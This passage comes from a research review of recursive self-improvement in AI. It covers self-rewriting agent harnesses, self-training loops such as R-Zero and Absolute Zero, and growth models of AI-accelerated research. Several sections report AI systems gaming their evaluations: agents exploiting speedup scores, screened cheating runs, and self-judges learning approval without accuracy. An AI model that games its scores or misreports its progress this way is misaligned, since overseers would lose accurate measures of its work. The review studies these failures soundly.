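The changes also carried over to another benchmark, though unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent. The improved harness also kept its advantage when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original harness.

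Some of the new features were better tools, such as an editor that could replace a single passage instead of a whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation these repeated attempts use.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent will get better at modifying itself as it gets better at coding, since self-modification is a coding task. They compared the full system with a version in which the initial agent made every change. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. So letting the agent that makes the changes change too seems to have helped over the whole run, although this was not a swap test.

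Other results suggest that agents that are better at coding are not always better at modifying themselves. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, research on a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that an agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' scores. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the successor therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

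Updating the improver, the agent that makes the changes, can also bring only a small benefit. In *SelfSearch* (2026), a similar system, keeping the improver fixed lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier rounds lowered it by about as much, 2.1 and 2.9 points respectively.

Harnesses can also become too specialized to the tasks they evolve on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, which raised its accuracy on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. Its final harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out software benchmarks. On the first benchmark, a harness evolved with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method scored 3.4 points lower than it had before evolving. In RRSI, another project, the version that scored highest on the development tasks scored within a point of the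 original harness on out-of-distribution tasks.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They note that the frozen language model limits what the system can achieve, and the system can't change its own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents.

### Making the improver editable

STOP was an earlier attempt to let a program improve its own improver. It scored each improver by the quality of the solutions it generated, and tested improvers from successive rounds on the same held-out tasks with the same initial solutions. Self-improvement helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models, so its success depended on the language model, which STOP couldn't change.

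Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. In the original system, a human-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. That procedure suits coding agents, and the system cannot alter it. A hyperagent combines the improver and the part that solves tasks (the solver) in one program and can edit all of it. The language model, tasks and evaluation stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

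Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times for 100 rounds on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tests, median accuracy on the papers rose from 0% to 71%, and the robotics score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With a fixed improver, the final results were 0% and 0.213. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each job reached 59% and 0.348, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents.

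The initial score of 0% on judging papers exaggerates the progress, because part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers. The first solver used the wrong format, so it would have scored zero however well the language model judged papers.

To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called imp@k. The improver produces up to $k$ new solvers, starting from a solver $A_0$. The solver that does best on validation tasks, $A_{\text{best}}$, then takes a separate test, on which $s$ is the score:

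$$\text{imp@}k = s(A_{\text{best}}) - s(A_0).$$

The improver itself stays fixed during this test, so the result reflects its skill at improving solvers and not any further change to itself.

They then moved hyperagents from the runs on papers and robotics to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The table gives median results from five repetitions with $k = 50$.

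| Solver | Improver | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Evolved on papers and robots | Initial | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Initial | Evolved on papers and robots | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Evolved on papers and robots | Evolved on papers and robots | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows form a successful swap test. Both improvers started from the same solver and had the same number of rounds, though not necessarily the same amount of computation. The evolved improver did far better, on a job not used to develop it. The results of moving only the improver appear in the paper's November 3, 2026 version, which is dated after the census closed.

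The evolved improvers had added features useful for almost any job. One kept a history of scores to show which changes had helped. Another stored notes about likely causes of failure and plans for the next round.

The result is strong evidence of a better improver, but the size of the gap is misleading. The initial solver again scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, and the initial improver usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. An improver that could fix the format would show a large gain even if it were no better at raising the score of a working grader. When Zhang and colleagues started from a working, human-designed grader, 200 rounds with an evolved improver raised its test accuracy only from 67% to 70%.

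The evolved improvers' advantage was also much smaller in a longer experiment that let the improvers keep changing. After 200 rounds on mathematics grading, hyperagents that had evolved on the earlier jobs reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier self-improvement had provided a head start, but there was no clear sign that it led to a higher final level or that gains compounded. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

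*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes further levels of control. Operators on the first level change the system, an agent on the second decides how to combine those changes, and an agent on the third revises the rules for deciding. In the paper's swap test, the updated improver led the original by only 2.3 points. That test began with a released system, so its result may be a better guide than the Hyperagents result to how much an improved improver adds to a working system.

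### AIDE² and the null loop

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of an agent that does AI research. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The agent sees a public score as it works, but the system then scores its chosen solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over a set of tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the harness and their grades and proposes a rewrite, which the system accepts if its grade is the highest so far.

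In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. That human-built agent also did all the rewriting in this run, using a more capable language model than the agents it rewrote. Each accepted agent became the starting point for the next rewrite but did none of the rewriting itself, so the improver stayed fixed.

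The seven changes that AIDE² accepted from 99 proposals are only weak evidence of progress. If no proposal had any real effect, the loop would still accept 4.2 of the 99 on average, and it would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. Srikanth and colleagues also report two other complete runs, which accepted two and four changes. If those runs also had 99 proposals each, chance alone would produce an average of 12.6 acceptances across the three runs, close to the 13 that AIDE² accepted in total.

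This comparison is rough because some of AIDE²'s proposals crashed and received no grade, and all the agents faced the same tasks, so their errors were probably correlated. Both facts lower the number of acceptances expected by chance. The size of the rise matters too, because in a null loop with 99 proposals, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the first. Noise alone would therefore produce a rise of 0.075 if its standard deviation were about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues say that differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs, but that doesn't show whether the noise was as large as 0.03.

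The accepted code gives mixed evidence. The final agent alternates among five strategies for writing solutions instead of always refining the best one. It also gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts in place of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. But another new feature, a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, never changed the agent's choice in any of the outside tests.

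One addition fixed a scoring script that failed every test case whenever a single case crashed. This kind of fix can raise the grade without making the agent better at research.

A stricter acceptance rule would make the count more informative. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a rule that compares each candidate with the current system on the same tasks and applies a significance test. Because later proposals depend on earlier decisions, REUSE divides one overall allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise in the run. It gives the part that proposes changes only the decision to accept or reject each one, which provides little information for exploiting the benchmark.

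Tests on outside benchmarks are much better evidence for AIDE². The system did not use these scores to decide which rewrites to accept, so lucky grades during the run could not inflate them. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research code (FML-Bench) and a physics-based weather model (WeatherBench 2). Within each benchmark, every agent had the same limits.

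| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Higher scores are better, and the margins are one standard error. The final agent beat the initial one on all four benchmarks, by more than three standard errors on the first three. Noise in the selection process can't plausibly explain these gains, so at least some of the accepted changes were real improvements, even though the number of acceptances could have arisen by chance.

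Of the four benchmarks, only the weather benchmark uses a type of task that was absent from the selection process. Both evolved agents found nearly the same improvement to the weather model in every run, whereas the initial and human-built agents each found a comparable improvement in at most one run. This is a large transfer gain on a new type of task, though it comes from three runs on a single task.

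Against the human-built agent, the final agent has a clear lead on ALE-Bench, a narrow one on MLE-Bench and practically none on FML-Bench.

The table also shows that the agent had made almost all of its progress on three of the four benchmarks by step 47. The two later changes brought a clear further gain only on ALE-Bench, although the grade that guided selection was still rising.

The improved harness also helped other language models, but not always. On MLE-Bench, it made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5, the strongest model Srikanth and colleagues tested there. On ALE-Bench, it raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, the model the agents had used during the run, above that of Fable 5 with the original harness.

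Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to exploit their scores. They asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then measured how much of the speedup remained when a program ran inside a real training job. The speedup mostly disappeared, or the program crashed, in 55% of cases at the start of the run and 32% at the end. The rate for the human-built agent was 39%, but with only 38 cases, the final agent and the human-built one differed by about three cases.

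Finally, Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent was also a better improver. They had the agent from step 47 run the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both started by rewriting the step-47 agent, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-built one.

The evolved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but results varied too much between runs to establish a difference in speed. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that a decisive one would be too expensive. AIDE² has produced a better research agent whose gains transfer, but there is no evidence yet that this agent is better at self-improvement than the human-built one.

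### Why the first candidate brings most of the gain

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoBench*, studied how gains arrive during a run. They asked five advanced language models to act as researchers and improve a separate, much weaker agent. Each researcher had up to 24 hours and could change the agent's weights and harness. It could study some tasks in detail and check candidate versions of the agent on a selection set that returned only scores, while the final result came from separate test tasks. The researcher was not rewriting itself, so the experiment tests one skill needed for recursive self-improvement, the ability to use feedback from an improved system to improve it again.

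The models made large gains overall. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, raised the average score of a 9-billion-parameter agent from 1.1% to 31.2%. The developers' own instruction-trained version of that agent scored 37.4% with a reference harness.

In runs that improved the agent, the first candidate typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest single improvement in 25 of the 28 improving runs that Xiao and colleagues reviewed and found free of cheating. This is partly because the initial agent could solve almost nothing, so the first version that used its tools correctly was likely to make a large difference.

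Progress also became rarer as a run went on. Among runs that produced five or more candidates, and leaving out the first one, new bests were less than half as frequent in the later half of the rounds as in the earlier half. Some decline is inevitable, because new bests become rarer even when a loop makes no use of feedback. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates within each run. The earlier candidates set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, but the later ones did not, so there was no sign in the second half that the agents were still turning feedback into progress.

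A change to the harness could undo the benefit of training. In one run, Astra trained the agent to solve five more tasks than the untrained model. It then revised the harness, and the same trained weights solved four fewer tasks than the untrained ones. After retraining with the new harness, the agent was ahead again, by four tasks.

The same dependence appeared across 35 systems with trained weights. They averaged 19.8% with the harness they had trained with and 2.6% with the reference harness, even though the reference harness helped the instruction-trained model. Improvements to the weights and the harness do not simply add up, so each round may have to repair earlier work before it can make progress.

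The researchers also differed in how they responded to bad results. Qwen3.8-max, one of the weaker ones, often decided to train the agent before checking whether training was needed. When training didn't help on a set of command-line tasks, it generated more data and trained again. On the same tasks, Astra gave up on training after one comparison and submitted the untrained model with a better harness. The two ended with nearly the same score, so the extra training made little difference.

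Qwen also often chose its final version by performance on the tasks that had supplied its training data, so a higher score could reflect either improvement or memorization of those tasks. Astra chose using the separate selection set, but its progress still slowed after the first large gain. In its longest run, of 16 candidates, only two late candidates set a new best. Both came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to match.

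A larger budget does not reliably restart progress. In *RSIGym* (2026), six AI research agents each tried to improve a language model on five benchmarks, with up to $500 per run. Scores rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of agent and benchmark. Doubling the budget for two of the agents on two software benchmarks gave mixed results, and how much the agents spent didn't explain their ranking. Progress also levelled off at very different points on different tasks. The best agent closed 97% of the available gap on a mathematics test but only 18% on a test of command-line work.

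### A robot that kept passing its tests

The robotics project from the previous section shows how a loop can keep accepting changes without making progress on its goal. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents rewrite a simulated robot's skills for 123 rounds over several weeks. The robot never completed its main task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Wang let people repair the testing system but not the robot's skills.

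Early in the run, the loop worked as intended. The condiments started out of the robot's view, and the robot kept reaching for similar objects. After Wang corrected the evaluator to report this cause, the agent asked for a model that could choose better viewpoints, found a bug in the model and turned the model into a working search skill. The robot then stopped failing for this reason.

The loop failed on the phrase "the top shelf" because the robot's vision models could find shelves but could not reliably tell which was the top one. The coding agent kept adding geometric rules to make up for this, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. The rules worked only from some viewpoints.

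A general vision-language model identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agent never proposed switching to that kind of model, and Wang had to suggest it. The agent then installed several, but the robot's code never called them. In each of the last 20 rounds, the robot failed to find the shelf in three of the four fridge scenes.

Even real improvements had little effect, because the task had about fifteen steps. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ once the robot reaches it, then improving step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$ raises the chance of completing all $m$ steps by

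$$\Delta S = \Big(\prod_{i<j} p_i\Big)\,\Delta p_j\,\Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{m} p_i\Big).$$

If each of fifteen steps succeeds half the time, the robot completes the task about 3 times in 100,000. Making one step perfect raises that to only 6 in 100,000, an improvement too small for any practical test of the whole task to detect. The robot also rarely reaches the later steps, so the agent gets little evidence about how to improve them. In the experiment, nearly all accepted changes were to perception, the first step. A better grasping skill won repeated comparisons in unfamiliar scenes, but the robot completed no task in the next five rounds.

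The testing system caused further stalls. The simulator reused the same four starting conditions for each task, and the robot's attempts at the fridge task were identical for more than a dozen rounds in a row, so the agent had nothing new to learn from. The system's memory also recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had tried them, and the agent stopped making such requests after reading those records.

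This was one long run without a control, and Wang switched to another language model partway through, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed. The loop relied on people, who made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every change to the robot's skills that the system accepted. The agent was the first to diagnose several of the faults, but Wang's rules did not let it fix them.

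## Do models trained on their own output keep improving?

Some self-improving systems change the language model's weights, which most agents that rewrite their harness don't do. The model produces problems or answers, something scores them, and the model trains on the best. Language models that score their own work have made most of their gains in the first round or two of training, then leveled off or gotten worse. Exact checks from outside the model may extend the gains, but the evidence doesn't yet show how far.

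### Self-play in board games

The strongest precedent is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and returns a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. A search then uses the network to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimizes

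$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game and $\pi(a)$ is the share of its effort that the search spent on move $a$. The network learns to predict who will win and to choose the search's moves directly. That makes the next search stronger.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after about four hours of a nine-hour training run. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6.

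The rules of the game determine who won, so the network can't score well with moves that only look good. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, so the games remain instructive. The search also still finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, which gives the network something to imitate.

However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so what one network learned about chess didn't help another learn Go. As a network improved, the games it played against itself became better training data, but the search procedure and the training rule stayed as people had written them. A network also can't improve beyond perfect play in its game.

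### Judging answers better than producing them

There is often no rule for deciding which answer to an open question is best. In self-rewarding training, a language model judges its own answers and learns from the ones it rates highly. This can work only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this difference the generation-verification gap.

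Write $J(f)$ for the average quality of the answers from model $f$, such as the share that are correct. A judge $g$ scores each answer $y$ to a question $x$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The gap is the improvement from reweighting the answers:

$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(\text{score}_g(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

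For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose that a share $p$ of its answers are correct, and that it accepts correct answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. If it keeps only the accepted answers, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If a model is right 40% of the time and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, about 54.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. The gap between that figure and its overall accuracy is 14.5 points. If it accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, however strict it is.

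Song and colleagues give three conditions for progress. The model's answers must vary in quality, its judgments must track that quality, and training must reproduce the quality of the selected answers. If training loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the selected answers' average quality, a round improves the model by at least the gap in average quality between the selected answers and the model's original answers, minus $\varepsilon$.

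They measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question from models of several families. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every method of judging. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every size tested, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models could take advantage of this. For one of them, 9% of all answers were correct, compared with 26% of those it selected.

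When Song and colleagues repeated the process on mathematics with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Part of the two smaller models' first-round gain came from learning the required answer format. The answers also became less varied. When allowed many attempts at each problem, a later version found a correct answer to fewer problems than an earlier version had.

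The gap can also shrink as a model improves, because its mistakes become harder to find. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and tested it on stronger models' answers, the gap was smaller.

### Sharpening

Judging its own answers gives a model no new information about the world, so why does it improve at all? Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that training concentrates probability on good answers the model could already produce. They call this sharpening. In the simplest version, the model's score for an answer is the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that it assigns to the whole answer, and $y^*(x)$ is the answer with the highest probability. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

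$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

In other words, it gives the original model's favorite answer nearly all the time, on nearly all questions.

How much sampling this takes depends on the coverage coefficient, which averages over questions:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ is 4 if the favorite answer always has a probability of one in four, and 1,000 if the probability is always one in a thousand. In the worst case, any method that only samples and scores the original model's answers needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$. Methods designed to explore unlikely answers sometimes need fewer.

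Sharpening improves accuracy only if the answers a model favors tend to be good. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. Complete sharpening makes the model always give its most frequent answer, so its accuracy rises to 100%. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, its accuracy falls to zero. Huang, Block and colleagues don't prove that favored answers are good, but they found supporting evidence in tests of seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of picking the most likely next word at each step.

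For a fixed starting model, sharpening can't raise accuracy above that of the answers the model already favors. A loop that keeps adding new questions might get past this limit, because training on one question can change which answer the model favors on another.

### What happens over successive rounds

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built such a loop from two copies of a language model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

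$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which suggests that the question is hard but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, treating the most common answer as correct. The table gives its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

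| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest model made 84% of its best gain in the first round, and the other two made practically all of theirs. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model for a fifth round, and the model's score fell to 42.9, almost back to its starting score.

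One cause is that the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. The accuracy of the Solver's training labels, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. In a second check, which used Gemini's answers, the smallest model started to decline after a round in which 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct.

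Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that model collapse, a loss of variety in models that train on generated data, also plays a part. To illustrate it, you can draw ten numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw ten numbers from that, and repeat. Each fit loses a tenth of the variance on average, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. After ten rounds, 35% of the original variance is left on average. Larger samples slow the loss, and new data from the original curve can stop it.

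Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge R-Zero's questions and found that the share of new questions that repeated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% during the run. R-Zero penalizes only similar wording within a batch, so the Challenger can reuse a question about chickens and rabbits by rewriting it to be about cars and wheels.

R-Diverse compares the code that would solve each new question, rather than the question's wording, with that of all earlier questions. It also mixes old questions into the Solver's training. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, with no decline. Repetition therefore seems to explain much of R-Zero's collapse, but five rounds are too few to show where R-Diverse would level off.

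Between rounds three and five, the gains were almost entirely in mathematics. The average mathematics score rose by 1.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the three tests of general knowledge and reasoning that Li and colleagues also used, the average went from 31.5 to 31.4 for the smaller model and from 35.3 to 35.5 for the larger one.

Earlier rounds did help outside mathematics, but it is unclear how much. R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the same three tests from 26.3 to 31.2. However, Huang, Yu and colleagues give two scores for the untrained model on one of these tests, 50.6 and 37.4. If the lower score is correct, the gain is almost twice as large.

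R-Zero also made later training on human-labeled mathematics problems more effective. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 when trained on those problems alone and 51.3 when two rounds of R-Zero came first. With a third round, it scored only 49.6, so too much self-training can make a model a worse starting point for later training, as well as lowering its final score.

Training the Challenger matters because the Challenger determines what the Solver can learn next. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose Challenger was not trained. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 points with the untrained Challenger and 7.4 with the trained one. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 and 5.1 points, respectively. Training the Challenger clearly helped, but the comparison did not swap in Challengers from successive rounds.

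### Learning to write one's own training data

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), is closer to meta-learning. In the inner loop, the model receives new information, writes its own training material, called a self-edit, and updates its weights by training on it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that lead to better results, so the model learns to write useful ones.

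Skill at writing self-edits could in principle remain useful as new information arrives. But when SEAL applied a series of self-edits, its performance on earlier tasks gradually declined. Its training did not reward retention, so this result is a baseline rather than a fundamental limit. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each edit for forgetting and rejects or scales down those that cause too much.

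### More convincing without being more correct

A model that trains on its own approval may learn to win approval without giving better answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on grade-school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model answered each question four times and judged its own answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Throughout, Zhou compared the answers with correct solutions that the model never saw, either when answering or when judging.

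Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy also stayed flat in runs of five rounds. Before training, keeping only accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to about 28%, according to the formula for the gap. After training, the same filter would have added only about one point, because the judge now accepted 91% of wrong answers.

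Other models also accepted many of the new wrong answers. A judge from the Gemma family accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% afterward. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only when all three agreed, still accepted 55%.

This is strong evidence that a model's approval of its own work can rise without the work improving. It is weaker evidence about whether self-judging can improve accuracy, because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. Even rewarding truly correct answers raised accuracy by only 3 points in this setup. When the model was allowed to reason, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and after training its acceptance rate was only 9 points above its accuracy.

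The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. It had accepted 71.9% when Zhou told it to recompute the answer but let it start from the proposed one. A related method, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer, also worked as a training reward and prevented the false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same. Zhou concludes that better checking makes errors detectable but doesn't by itself create new ability.

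### What outside checks can add

Defenders of self-training can reply that these limits apply to a model that learns only from its own judgments. Running a program shows what it does, whether or not the model predicted it. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even if the model rated it as unlikely to work. These checks supply new information, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero. Programming and mathematics also have no upper limit comparable to perfect play in Go.

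Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tested this idea with a Python interpreter. A single model writes a short program and an input for it, and the interpreter runs the program to find the correct output. The model then practices three kinds of problem: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits several examples. Running code checks every answer. If the model solves a task in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

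$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Hard tasks therefore earn the most, provided that the model solves them at least occasionally.

The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for code rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which was not part of the training. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. However, the developers' instruction-trained version of the general 7-billion-parameter model already scored 37.0 on mathematics, so much of the 15-point gain may be ability that ordinary training can also bring out.

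Gains beyond mathematics and code were smaller. When Huang, Yu and colleagues evaluated Absolute Zero on their general tests, it improved two Qwen models by 3.0 and 2.4 points, and two weaker models by 8.6 and 6.7 points.

Exact checking did not always produce the larger gain. On mathematics, R-Zero's majority vote beat Absolute Zero's exact checks by 3.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1 point with an 8-billion-parameter one, though R-Zero practiced mathematics and Absolute Zero practiced code. The clearest sign that exact checking helps is that Absolute Zero's gains lasted longer. On code-reasoning tests, its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps, although its 3-billion-parameter model had leveled off. R-Zero's models had all passed their peak by 60 steps. The two systems used different models and batch sizes, so these runs don't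 show how much of the difference came from the checks.

Researchers have extended such loops to more kinds of task. *MM-Zero* (2026) has one copy of a model propose a picture, another write code that draws it and a third answer questions about it. Its models improved on a range of image-reasoning benchmarks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that look up answers with an external search tool. *LongZero* (2026) covers questions about long documents, for which the model must also write the document and keep it consistent with the answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples to work from.

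Even with an exact check, two obstacles remain. First, the model has to produce a correct answer before the check can confirm it, which could take about a million attempts on a hard task. Training on easier tasks first may gradually raise its success rate, which would take the model beyond what sharpening its original answers could achieve. The second obstacle is that this progress can continue only with a steady supply of tasks of the right difficulty.

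The other obstacle is that checking an answer doesn't show whether the task was worth learning. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it leads to further results, and Absolute Zero's reward favors any program whose output is hard to predict, even one that only does tedious arithmetic. Learning to propose better tasks has helped only modestly so far. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve tasks, its overall score rose by 5.6 points. Training it to propose tasks as well added another 1.4 points.

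## Is AI's growing share of AI research producing gains without limit?

At an AI company, the self-improvement loop includes much more than in any of these experiments. AI models help researchers write code, run experiments and prepare data, and the results go into a new model, which helps build the next one. The company also hires people and buys chips. Measured progress sped up in 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI use probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Whether this continues depends largely on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

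### A growth model with two exponents

Economists who study research often use a simple model. Write $A$ for the level of AI capability and $E$ for research effort. The growth rate of capability is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\frac{E^a}{A^b},$$

where $k$ sets the unit of time. The exponent $a$ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $b$ describes how much harder progress becomes as capability rises and the easy ideas run out.

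Now suppose that AI does the research, so effort rises in proportion to capability. Replacing $E$ with $A$ gives a growth rate of

$$k\,A^{a-b}.$$

Growth speeds up if $a$ is larger than $b$, stays exponential if they are equal and slows down if $a$ is smaller. Each doubling of capability takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the one before. The table gives the time in months if the first doubling takes a year.

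| Doubling | $a=1$, $b=0.5$ | $a=b$ | $a=0.5$, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 272 |
| All ten | 40 | 120 | 898 |

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, capability would become infinite after 41 months. That is impossible, so growth must depart from the equation before then, though the equation can't be used to predict when. Acceleration therefore doesn't rule out a limit. With the exponents reversed, growth slows so much that the tenth doubling takes almost 23 years, but this doesn't imply a limit. Capability still has no ceiling, just as there was none for the gains of 10 divided by the round number.

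### What past research suggests about the exponents

If growth is steady, $E^a/A^b$ must be constant. That gives a way to estimate the ratio of the exponents from history:

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\text{growth rate of capability}}{\text{growth rate of effort}}.$$

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) collected such figures for several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* From 1971 to 2014, the density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7% a year, a ratio of about 5. Even so, doubling the density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, the ratio is only about 0.3.

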